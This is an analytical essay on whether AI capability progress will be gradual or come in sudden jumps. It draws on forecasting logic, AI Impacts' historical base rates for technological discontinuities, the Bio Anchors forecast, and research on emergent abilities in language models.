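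Pope is right about training, but much of what a model works out during a task is lost afterwards unless somebody saves it in notes or uses it to train a later model. If millions of copies could reliably pool their discoveries every day, they would gain something like what humans gained from culture. But developers know about this possibility and can save and share a little more with each new system, so gradual improvement is more likely than it was for our ancestors, who couldn't foresee what culture would give them.

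### Copies, hardware and short generations

Computers copy files almost perfectly, so AI has no critical point ahead in how accurately it can pass on a trained model. But copying makes sudden effects more likely, because it lets a new ability spread at once. A person who learns surgery must spend years teaching the next surgeon, whereas a developer can run a thousand copies of an AI that has learned it.

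The benefit for discovering new things may be smaller. In Henrich's formula, going from 1,000 learners to a million raises the hardest skill they can sustain from an α/β of about 7.5 to about 14.4. But copies tend to share biases, and if they all make the same mistakes, β is close to zero and the extra copies add almost nothing. Developers can give the copies different instructions and training, though this takes work.

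Extra hardware could either smooth AI progress or make its jumps larger. Ngo pointed out in 2020 that if computing power can substitute for new ideas, its steady growth will smooth over the gaps between discoveries. If a new idea instead lets developers make better use of all the hardware they have, a late discovery could produce a much larger jump than an early one. He thought this second possibility was becoming more plausible as researchers relied less on specialised human knowledge and more on methods that improve with computing power. Early humans had no such reserve of hardware, because the number of brains available to use a good idea could grow only as fast as people had children.

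AI can also pass through generations much faster. In the simple model with 95 percent copying, knowledge grows by 3 percent a generation and doubles about every 23 generations, which is nearly 600 years for humans. If an AI could learn from its predecessor and teach its successor in a week, knowledge would double in less than six months, so it could double between one released model and the next.

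## Whether assuming a smooth curve only reflects ignorance

The human case is a single example, so Yudkowsky's argument also relies on a claim about forecasters. He thinks people picture a complicated system as one smooth curve only when they don't know what is inside it. If he is right, a smooth forecast of AI progress may reflect the forecaster's ignorance more than the likely course of AI.

### A line that no history follows

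Suppose an ability will arrive all at once in one of the next ten years, each equally likely. AI has none of the ability before it arrives and all of it afterwards. A forecaster who averages over the ten possible histories gets a straight line:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the ability at the end of the year (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
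| Chance that it arrives this year if it hasn't yet | 1/10 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

After five years, AI has the whole ability in five of the ten histories and none of it in the other five. Half the ability is therefore the correct average, but it happens in none of the histories.

The chances in the bottom row rise because the forecaster is certain that the ability will arrive within the decade. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* points out that this reasoning works only for things that must happen eventually. If the forecaster gives the ability only a 50 percent chance of arriving in the decade, again spread evenly, the chance for the coming year rises from 5 percent at the start to 9 percent after nine years without the ability arriving. The chance that it arrives within the decade falls from 50 percent to 9 percent over the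 same nine years.

A forecaster's beliefs can also change smoothly when what they are forecasting doesn't. A comment under *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes a catastrophe with a 50 percent chance of happening, spread evenly over ten years. The forecaster's probability moves by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week, but jumps to 100 percent if the catastrophe comes.

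A forecast can therefore form a smooth curve without predicting that AI progress will be smooth. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would transform the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. These figures lie on a smooth curve, but the curve shows probabilities, and it could look the same whether the change took twenty years or one night.

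One can tell which kind of forecast somebody is making by asking how large the biggest gain in a single year will be. In the ten-year example, the biggest gain is certain to be 100 points, even though the average is 10 points a year. Somebody who expects steady growth would answer 10.

Yudkowsky is right that averaging over unknown dates produces smooth curves that aren't evidence of a smooth path. But Christiano expects a smooth path because competitors will build slightly worse versions first, and Ngo expects one because humans will fill the gaps. These arguments may fail, but they are about how AI development works, so pointing out the forecaster's ignorance doesn't answer them.

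### Equal averages, unequal risks

Averages can also hide the chance of a very large change. Suppose one share's price changes every year by an amount that follows a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £1. Another share's price usually doesn't change, but each year it has a 1 percent chance of moving by £10, with up and down equally likely.

Both shares have an average yearly change of zero. They also have the same variance (the average squared change) of 1, since 1 percent of 10² is 1. But a yearly move of more than £5 happens on average about once in 1.7 million years for the restless share and once in a hundred years for the quiet one.

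An investor may not see the difference in past prices. If the quiet share also wobbled by a pound or so each year, an investor with twenty years of prices would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no jump, in which case they would probably mistake it for the restless share. Even fifty years of prices would contain no jump 61 percent of the time. A forecaster who knows only the trend in AI progress and its usual variation is in a similar position.

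### Changing one's mind in advance

Yudkowsky made a related argument just before he brought up thresholds. He said he had often changed his mind after learning something specific about a subject, then realised that almost any specific fact would have moved him the same way. He thought that in such cases people should change their minds before they learn the details.

His fullest example is in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with people who predict the date of human-level AI from the computing power of the brain. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that the comparison is useless. Yudkowsky thinks comparing computing power looks better only because we know much less about how brains and future AIs use computation.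 He argues that if any real knowledge would make us abandon this comparison too, we should abandon it now.

The same reasoning could apply to thresholds. If people who learn how a complex system works nearly always end up expecting more jumps, those who don't yet know how it works should expect more jumps too.

The argument depends on a rule of probability that Yudkowsky explained in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Let H be a hypothesis, such as "AI progress will contain a large jump", and let E be a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

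P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given no E) × P(no E)

The left side is today's belief, and the right side is the average of the two possible later beliefs, each weighted by its probability. Today's belief must therefore equal the belief one expects to have later, on average.

For example, a forecaster might give a large jump a 30 percent chance, but expect that learning how AI works would raise this to 50 percent in nine cases out of ten. Even if the tenth case lowered it to zero, the forecaster's estimate would average 45 percent after learning this. These beliefs are inconsistent, so the forecaster should either raise the current estimate to at least 45 percent or expect the details to raise it less often or by less.

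The rule allows people to predict which way their beliefs will move. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes somebody who is 99 percent sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. This person will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but the 1 percent chance of dropping to zero exactly balances that. Likewise, somebody who thinks a jump in AI progress is 40 percent likely can expect, with 80 percent probability, to move up to 45 percent, as long as they would otherwise drop to 20 percent.

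The chance that a belief will become x times as strong can't be more than 1/x, because otherwise the average of the possible future beliefs would exceed today's belief. Somebody who gives a large jump a 5 percent chance must therefore think it at most 25 percent likely that they will ever give it a 20 percent chance.

Carlsmith had broken the rule himself. In an earlier report, he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI existing by then at 65 percent, which implied a risk of about 8 percent if such AI was built. He later realised that he expected to be much more worried than that once he was facing such AI, so 5 percent was too low. The kind of mistake Yudkowsky had in mind does therefore happen. But to correct forecasts about thresholds in the same way, we would have to know that people generally expect more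 thresholds once they learn the details.

### Details that moved Ngo both ways

In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said his own experience had been the opposite. He had once found the comparison with human evolution fairly convincing, but learning about the role of culture had moved him away from Yudkowsky's view.

Looking into the details had also made Ngo doubt Yudkowsky's reply that people could run more of an AI, because in 2021 it was hard to improve a neural network's answers by giving it more computing power while it worked. Yudkowsky answered that researchers would probably replace designs with this limitation because of it. He was right about this, as reasoning models since about 2024 have given better answers when they compute for longer.

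Soares, who was moderating, asked Yudkowsky to clarify his claim about predictable changes of mind or back down from it. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to make the general argument for exactly what Ngo cared about, partly because he didn't understand Ngo's model. He also felt he couldn't give specifics, because describing a correct theory of how to build general AI would be dangerous and an argument from an incorrect one would be unsound. He then offered the argument about thresholds as a "possible viewpoint to try".

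Later in the conversation, thinking through the steps needed to invent nanotechnology moved Ngo the other way. He became more sympathetic to the idea that general AI would bring a sharp discontinuity, though he also came to expect general AI to take longer. His experience doesn't disprove Yudkowsky's claim, which allows for exceptions. But if some details favour smoothness and others favour a jump, a person can't know beforehand which the next details will favour.

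Yudkowsky did suggest why details might favour jumps. He said that anything turns out to be "heavy-tailed" once you look at it in detail, because it has several pieces and doesn't work until all of them are there. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme results are much more common than on a bell curve. Many machines do need all their pieces to work. But a system can also have spare parts, substitutes and people who step in when something fails, and someone who hasn't looked at the details will miss these too.

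Yudkowsky's example of a watch illustrates both possibilities. He used it to argue that things look less connected when we can't see the machinery behind them. The second hand and the minute hand share a battery and a timing mechanism, but someone who knows nothing about watches might think they move for unrelated reasons. The shared battery creates a threshold, because both hands stop when it runs down. The gears keep the relationship between the hands smooth, with the second hand moving at exactly sixty times the speed of the minute hand for years.

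### When errors have a known direction

Sometimes we can tell which way an estimate is wrong without knowing the right answer. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a forecaster calculates that evolution used about 10⁴³ computer operations to produce the human brain, and treats this as the amount needed to build human-level AI. Another character suggests that unknown errors are equally likely in either direction, so one should keep the middle estimate and widen the range around it. Yudkowsky objects that the figure is almost certainly too high, because people look for methods that need less computation than repeating the whole of evolution, and they rarely forget the ones they find.

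This works because there is a reason for the error to go one way. Yudkowsky doesn't have an equally strong reason to think that people who don't know a system's parts will underestimate its jumps. They may overestimate them instead, for example by expecting a new invention to change everything at once because they don't know how much work must follow.

In the same dialogue, an opponent objects that Yudkowsky can't call an estimate worthless and also say in which direction it is wrong. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice to that" but separates the two claims. He thinks the brain-based estimate tells us very little, and he has other reasons for thinking that AI will come sooner. Arguments about thresholds need the same separation. If someone assumes a smooth curve only out of ignorance, we can discard the curve, but we still need a separate reason to expect a jump.

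### Unknown sizes and dates

In the ten-year example, the forecaster knows that the whole ability will arrive in one jump. Somebody who didn't know the parts wouldn't know this. If the ability consists of many equal pieces that arrive independently at random times in the decade, the average forecast is the same straight line. The average gain per year is 10 points however many pieces there are, but its standard deviation is 30 points with one piece, 3 points with 100, and 0.3 with 10,000. The forecaster's ignorance produces the line in every case and doesn't indicate how many pieces there are.

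Even if a trend is smooth, people can't predict when it will reach a critical point unless they know where that point is. Yudkowsky has a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, he says, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows what the minimum is now. Similarly, suppose the computing power used to train AI grows exactly tenfold every two years, and a critical point lies somewhere between ten and a trillion times today's level. AI could reach it in anywhere from two to 24 years, however precisely people have measured the trend.

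Yudkowsky concludes from this that, unless people know something special about timing, they should adopt policies that work with no more than two years of warning. This is sensible advice for anyone who takes large jumps seriously, but a jump that comes with little warning need not come soon.

### A simple curve that mostly worked

A forecaster who knows very little about the parts of a system can still predict it fairly well from a simple curve. Cotra's 2020 report is a useful test because its assumptions were public in advance, so Yudkowsky's complaint about smooth graphs drawn afterwards doesn't apply to it.

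The Bio Anchors report assumed that progress would come mostly from steady growth in effective compute, through more computing power and better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that this assumption of smooth, measurable progress was mostly right. Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of method to make such calculations irrelevant, but none had done so by early 2026. The review counts only two kinks in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024.

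The forecast date was much less accurate. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms became about 200 percent more efficient each year instead of 30 percent. She had based the lower figure mostly on one paper and had said that she had thought least about this part of the model. At the actual rate, each year brought about 1.85 years of the progress she expected. After five years the forecast was more than four years behind, without any jump in progress. Putting the newer growth figures into Davidson's later version of the model moves its estimate for general AI from 2043 to 2030.

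Cotra had missed a steeper slope, so her ignorance mattered a great deal even though it didn't conceal a threshold. Her range was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to AI arriving as early as many forecasters had come to expect by 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had noticed that the model used single fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. Replacing them with ranges would have made very early dates more likely.

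This is only one forecast, and a few years of steady growth can't rule out a rare jump later, as the quiet share shows. But the forecast is some evidence that a simple curve can be useful even if the person drawing it doesn't understand the mechanism.

### What would count against a threshold

The rule about expected beliefs also restricts people who expect thresholds. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky quotes the priest Friedrich Spee, who described in 1631 how courts condemned accused witches. The courts treated an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they treated a good life the same way, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. If one of these was evidence of guilt, the other had to be evidence of innocence.

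Carlsmith recalls overhearing a person worried about AI say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. This is a mistake, because if seeing some evidence would make people more worried, not seeing it has to make them at least a little less worried. Somebody who treats a jump in AI progress as proof of thresholds, and steady progress as a sign that the threshold is still ahead, is making the same mistake.

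The claim that "there will be some threshold" is too vague to test, because nearly everyone on both sides agrees with it. A useful claim specifies a metric, a size and a period, for example that a particular capability index will gain at least ten years of progress in one step within the next five years. Suppose the threshold view gives this a 60 percent chance and the smooth view gives it 5 percent, and a forecaster starts out with 50 percent belief in each view. The forecaster's belief in the threshold view should rise to about 92 percent if the jump happens and fall to about 30 percent if it doesn't. Since the forecaster gives the jump a 32.5 percent chance, the average of these later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 50 percent.

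### How much ignorance should change a forecast

Not knowing the mechanism is a good reason to give large jumps more weight than a smooth model would. If a forecaster sees a 90 percent chance that AI progress behaves like the restless share and a 10 percent chance that it behaves like the quiet one, that 10 percent raises the chance of a very large change in any given year from less than one in a million to about one in a thousand. The difference matters a lot when the change could do enormous harm.

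Even so, the forecaster should give such a change only about a 2 percent chance of happening in the next twenty years, and has no reason to think it more likely in one year than another. Somebody who thinks a large jump is likely must believe that jumps of that size are common in systems like AI, or that a particular feature of AI will cause one, and ignorance is not a reason to believe either.

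## Estimating the chance of a jump from the history of technology

One way to estimate how common jumps are in systems like AI is to count how often they have happened in other technologies. Forecasters call this frequency a base rate. An insurer who knows only a new driver's age likewise starts from the accident rate for that age group and adjusts it later. For AI, the base rate depends on which technologies we compare it with and what we count as a jump.

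### How AI Impacts chose its cases

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering rewards, and looking through Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. Its researchers then looked for figures on anything the new technology might have improved. For example, if somebody had told them that fishing hooks suddenly became stronger in 1997, they might have looked up the strength of hooks, their cost, and the number of fish one hook could catch. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

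At each new record, a researcher decided what trend the earlier records suggested. They used a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly followed another curve, and took the average rate of progress between the first and last records in the stretch. The researchers kept the old trend after one sudden gain and started a faster one only after two in a row.

A single change of pace can therefore produce two discontinuities. In about 2650 BC, the Pyramid of Djoser raised the record height of structures from 13 to 62.5 metres. The next pyramid, at Meidum, counted as another large discontinuity because the average pace still included thousands of years of very slow progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) classes Djoser as what AI Impacts calls a robust discontinuity, meaning a clear break from an established trend. It doesn't class Meidum as robust, because it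 was unclear what trend to expect after such a leap.

### What the search found

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, with these results:

| | More than 10 years | More than 100 years | More than 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Separate events behind them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

The ten events in the last column are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the intercontinental missile, a superconductor that worked at a record temperature, and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War.

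The trends averaged 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or one in a thousand years, with every trend weighted equally regardless of its length. Dividing the number of discontinuities of any size by the total number of years gives only about 0.02 percent a year, because some trends begin thousands of years ago with hardly any data.

AI Impacts calls its findings a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends, because it deliberately chose trends that looked jumpy. But it may have missed some discontinuities, because it examined certain trends only for short periods. Grace afterward thought discontinuities were more common than she had expected, partly because the team found many where it wasn't particularly looking, but she still thought they were not that common.

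Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change of pace, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards than before.

### Jumps made by two gradual trends

Two of the ten events show how a threshold can turn gradual progress into a jump. Aeroplanes became faster year after year, but they couldn't set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, only six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, their plane was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the transatlantic record rose in one step to reflect sixteen years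 of progress in aircraft speed.

Intercontinental missiles brought a similar jump in 1957, in the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic. Such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to get across. The previous record was 288 knots, set by a plane. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump, because any rocket able to cross the ocean would have to be far faster than a plane.

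This supports Yudkowsky's claim that thresholds can produce large jumps, but these two thresholds weren't hidden. Anyone could look up the width of the Atlantic, for example. A steadily improving AI might produce the same kind of jump if it can't work alone until its error rate falls below a certain level, and people could predict that jump only if they knew the level.

### The atomic bomb

Before 1945, the most powerful explosives had taken over a thousand years to improve from about half the strength of TNT per kilogram to almost twice its strength, doubling about every 600 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT per kilogram. That was more than 11 doublings beyond the best earlier explosives, or about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace. Other reasonable ways of estimating the earlier trend give more than 3,000 years, according to AI Impacts'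 *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

AI Impacts suggests that this jump happened mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. People often attribute the jump to the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material. The explosion couldn't have happened without a critical mass, but this requirement doesn't explain why the explosion was thousands of times stronger.

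The early atomic bombs were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive energy than conventional explosives. In 2014 dollars, the energy of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT itself and $5,600 from ammonium nitrate. From an early atomic bomb, it cost about $16,800 counting only the expense of building one more, or $111,000 counting an equal share of the whole wartime project for each of the first nine. These estimates are rough, and they include the whole atomic bomb but only the explosive in a conventional one.

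The bomb is weak evidence for the argument that investment smooths progress in the things people care about most. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, doubts that this argument explains the bomb, because a few years earlier even physicists generally thought such a weapon impossible, so nobody had been waiting for it to become affordable. Grace also notes that an atomic bomb needed one plane while the equivalent in TNT needed a great many, and that planes and crews cost far more than bombs. The cost of destroying a city may well have jumped even if the cost of the explosive didn't.

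### The telegraph

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from London to New York was by ship, which took more than a week. That year, a seabed cable carried 98 words from Queen Victoria in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts this at a discontinuity of 2,085 years for a 140-character message. The cable failed after six weeks. Its lasting successor in 1866 was much faster and was another discontinuity, of 1,335 years.

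The size of the jump depends on the length of the message. At the first cable's speed, a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The jump also depends on the message having to cross an ocean. People had been sending signals between towers on land for decades, but those signals couldn't cross the Atlantic, so they never affected the transatlantic record.

The jump disappears on a broader metric, the rate at which a technology carries information multiplied by the distance it carries it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no discontinuity in this metric between 1840 and 2015 equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. (The group later noted errors in this study that it hasn't corrected, though it thinks the conclusion probably stands.) But a merchant who wanted yesterday's cotton price would have noticed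 a dramatic change that the broader metric doesn't show.

### Royal Navy ships

The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships has 11 discontinuities or none, depending on the curve. The largest was 77 years, when the iron-hulled Warrior appeared in 1860. The curve that removes them all is a hyperbola,

tonnage = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. On this curve, 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line.

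But the line reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives infinitely large ships. As AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) explains, no ship can be further ahead of this curve than the time left until that date. Warrior was nine years ahead, almost the maximum. The Great Eastern, a civilian ship launched in 1858 with about six times the volume of any other ship, was 416 years ahead of the exponential but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, the maximum possible. No other ship exceeded its length for more than forty years. The hyperbola fits the earlier growth well, but in the 1860s its predictions for the next decade would have been terrible.

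In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere ran into the same problem with the time it takes to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was about one year ahead of a linear trend but 27.5 years ahead of an exponential one. The larger figure is more sensible because the linear trend eventually predicts negative travel times.

### One trend or fifty

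At 0.001 a year, a single trend has about a 1 percent chance of a large robust discontinuity in the next ten years. Fifty trends followed for ten years make 500 trend-years. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them jumps is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39

or 39 percent. With 200 trends it is 86 percent. "Will this metric jump?" and "Will something jump?" therefore have very different answers, even though the rate is the same.

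The first question matters to someone who relies on one measure, such as AI's success rate at hacking, and the second matters to someone who wants to be ready for any surprise. If someone looks through fifty metrics and reports only the one that jumped, that jump is weak evidence, because at least one of the fifty would jump fairly often by chance. A single jump in AI would be much stronger evidence for the threshold view if someone had named the metric in advance.

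Real trends aren't independent, because one event can move several of them. The 14 large robust discontinuities came from only ten events. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, for example, caused a jump in the speed at which both passengers and weapons could cross the Atlantic. If fifty AI metrics always jumped together, the chance of seeing any jump in a decade would fall back to 1 percent. The expected number of jumps would be half a jump per decade whether the metrics jumped together or independently, so a shared cause would make the events that produce jumps rarer but far more serious.

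Yearly rates can also understate the chance that progress reaches an important level in a jump. The George Washington Bridge, for instance, nearly doubled the record span, so every length in between became possible at once. Large robust discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend. If AI progress resembled these trends, AI would have roughly a one in seven chance of reaching any given level, such as the ability to do all of a scientist's work, during a large jump. This figure is probably too high because it comes from the same jumpy trends.

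### A less selective sample

Sempere wanted an estimate that didn't start from suspected jumps, so for *A prior for technological discontinuities* he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24 percent of the list.

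Sempere guessed that about a third of the big discontinuities would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards. That makes four technologies in 50, which he rounds to 10 percent. Leaving out printing, the first big discontinuity came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. He converts this to a chance of about 1 percent a year for a technology that has a big discontinuity, and therefore 0.1 percent a year for a technology picked at random.

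This matches AI Impacts' figure, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. AI Impacts counted jumps per metric, and a technology such as aviation has dozens of metrics. Sempere's estimate also relies on his quick judgement, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many.

Someone who had worked on AI Impacts' study offered a partial check in the discussion. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, including seven that Sempere had called plausibly big discontinuities. It found discontinuities in three of those seven, all large and robust. That is close to the third that Sempere had assumed, though seven cases are too few to settle much.

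Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30 percent chance that it ever has a large robust discontinuity and, if it does, a chance of about 2 percent a year. Together, these give a chance of about 5 percent over the next ten years. He based the adjustment on his experience as a forecaster, with no formal method, and said more thought might change it substantially.

### Whether AI belongs in the comparison

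Before it finished its search, AI Impacts reviewed 11 arguments that AI progress is especially likely to jump. None persuaded it to give AI a higher chance than the base rate for other technologies, though it considered the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed. It often replied that other technologies share the same feature. For example, developers can cheaply copy any program, not just an AI, and a new program such as an audio player usually replaces one that is only slightly worse.

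Such replies depend on jumps being rare elsewhere. At the time, AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, but it eventually found 88. The higher count weakens the general reply, though it doesn't show that AI is special. AI Impacts also said it would expect more jumps if recent AI progress turned out to include one on a metric that people had been trying to improve.

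AI Impacts' historical search included only two AI trends, and neither jumped. *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the ratings of the best chess programs never leapt ahead by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018, and a four-year gain in 2008 stood out. The other trend was the error rate in ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. Every team mislabelled at least 25 percent of the photographs in 2010 and 2011, while AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled only 16.4 percent in 2012.

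AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's advance at less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though that rate was based on only two years of data. AlexNet led much of the field to switch to neural networks, so an advance can change the direction of AI research without being a discontinuity on the obvious metric.

A base rate from bridges and ships may be the wrong one for AI, and nobody has a base rate for inventing a general substitute for human thought. Grace found 4.6 discontinuities per trend in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 in the other trends. Many of those jumps happened because somebody chose to pay for a bigger object. AI developers can do that too when they train a bigger model, but a new algorithm may have more in common with a new superconductor.

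AI Impacts' method also leaves out steps from zero to one, though the threshold view may be mostly about such steps. AI Impacts argues that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some older and broader metric, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The first transatlantic flight is an example, because earlier crossings by ship provided a trend to compare it with. But the argument works only if somebody has been measuring the broader quantity, and AI Impacts concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad metrics.

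A critic of Sempere's study thought it was almost useless for assessing risk, because a historian with enough records and hindsight can make nearly anything look continuous. The critic suggested asking instead whether a change came suddenly for large groups of people who had to respond to it. European ships may have grown steadily for centuries, but that wouldn't have helped the Aztecs prepare. This is a good test of how much warning people get, though it can count even smooth progress as a jump for anyone who wasn't watching.

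### Years are a harsh unit for AI

Measuring jumps in years makes them easy to find in slow fields and hard to find in fast ones. The Washington Monument was about 6 percent taller than the previous record holder, yet it counts as a discontinuity of more than 100 years, though not a robust one, because the record had stood for centuries. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant imagined a secret American project that had spent a trillion dollars on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Spending would have jumped 10,000-fold, but computing power for AI had been growing so fast that this would have counted as slightly less than four years of progress.

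At that pace, even a moderate discontinuity would require a jump of more than ten-billion-fold. A base rate for 100-year jumps is therefore almost no help in judging whether AI could change enough in a single step to catch everyone unprepared.

Counting records instead of years avoids part of this problem. On average, 1.4 percent of the new data points in AI Impacts' trends were large robust discontinuities. If developers set a new record on some AI metric every six months, and each record had a 1.4 percent chance of being an equally striking leap for its field, the chance of at least one such leap in ten years would be about 25 percent instead of 1 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because AI Impacts chose trends that appeared to contain jumps, and a record set six months after the previous one is less likely to be a leap than one set decades later.

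## Sudden and gradual learning inside AI models

Researchers can train the same AI model dozens of times, stop at any moment and look inside, whereas nobody can rerun the invention of the aeroplane to see whether the jump happens again. Such training experiments are the most direct evidence about thresholds in AI, although most use models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

### What training improves

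A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by giving every possible token a probability. If the token that comes next had probability p, the model's loss (prediction error) is −ln p. The loss is 0.7 if p was 50 percent and 4.6 if it was 1 percent. In each step of training, a program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss.

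Average loss falls smoothly as models get bigger. It roughly follows a power law,

loss = (c / N)^a

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are constants. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured an exponent a of about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of openly available models. At that rate, ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 17 percent. (The largest of the seven models didn't fit the curve.) People use models for particular tasks, though, and scores on those tasks can behave very differently from the loss.

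### Abilities that appear at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. A well-known case is adding three-digit numbers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the scores as 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for one with 13 billion and 80 percent for one with 175 billion. The largest model is about thirteen times the size of the second largest, so the scores don't show how steep the rise is between them.

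Some techniques also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only at around 100 billion parameters. Training a model to follow instructions made it worse at 8 billion parameters or fewer and better at about 100 billion. But another team soon got similar gains from smaller models of a different design, so the critical size depends on the model's design and training.

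Wei and colleagues also describe a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the computing power. The obstacle was scale, so it is risky to infer from a model's failures that it lacks some essential ingredient.

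### Changing the score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model has to get every digit right to score a point, steady improvement on single digits looks sudden, for the same reason that steady improvement on single steps looks sudden in a project with many steps.

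"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the way answers are scored. GPT-3 models of different sizes multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scores jumped with model size when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when the same answers were marked by how many digits were wrong. On a much longer test, even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right, so their earlier scores of zero had come partly from tests too short to detect rare successes.

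Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, one for multiple-choice questions and one for exact answers. These metrics are also among the most common in the collection, so the figure is less striking than it looks. On several tests where Google's LaMDA model had seemed to improve suddenly, the jump disappeared under a graded metric. They also produced "emergent abilities" in image models by choosing a suitable metric, though they knew of no earlier reports of such abilities in those models.

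*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, replies that the all-or-nothing metric is often the one people care about. A bank, for example, can't use a sum with one wrong digit. It is also unclear whether anyone can predict the all-or-nothing score from the graded one, and researchers may choose the graded metric only after seeing the jump. This is Yudkowsky's complaint about graphs drawn in retrospect, and Schaeffer and colleagues' results don't resolve it.

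A graded metric can also improve without any gain in ability. The Brier score, the metric that removed LaMDA's jumps, adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always answers "A" with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 percent averages 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, yet neither model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

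*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises this objection. Its main experiment compared models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points in training. On some tests, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell below a certain value, about the same for all three sizes, and then it improved. The turning point remained under graded metrics. Developers can predict loss quite well, so they could predict when such an ability will appear if they knew the loss it requires. But they learn that value only from models that have already passed it.

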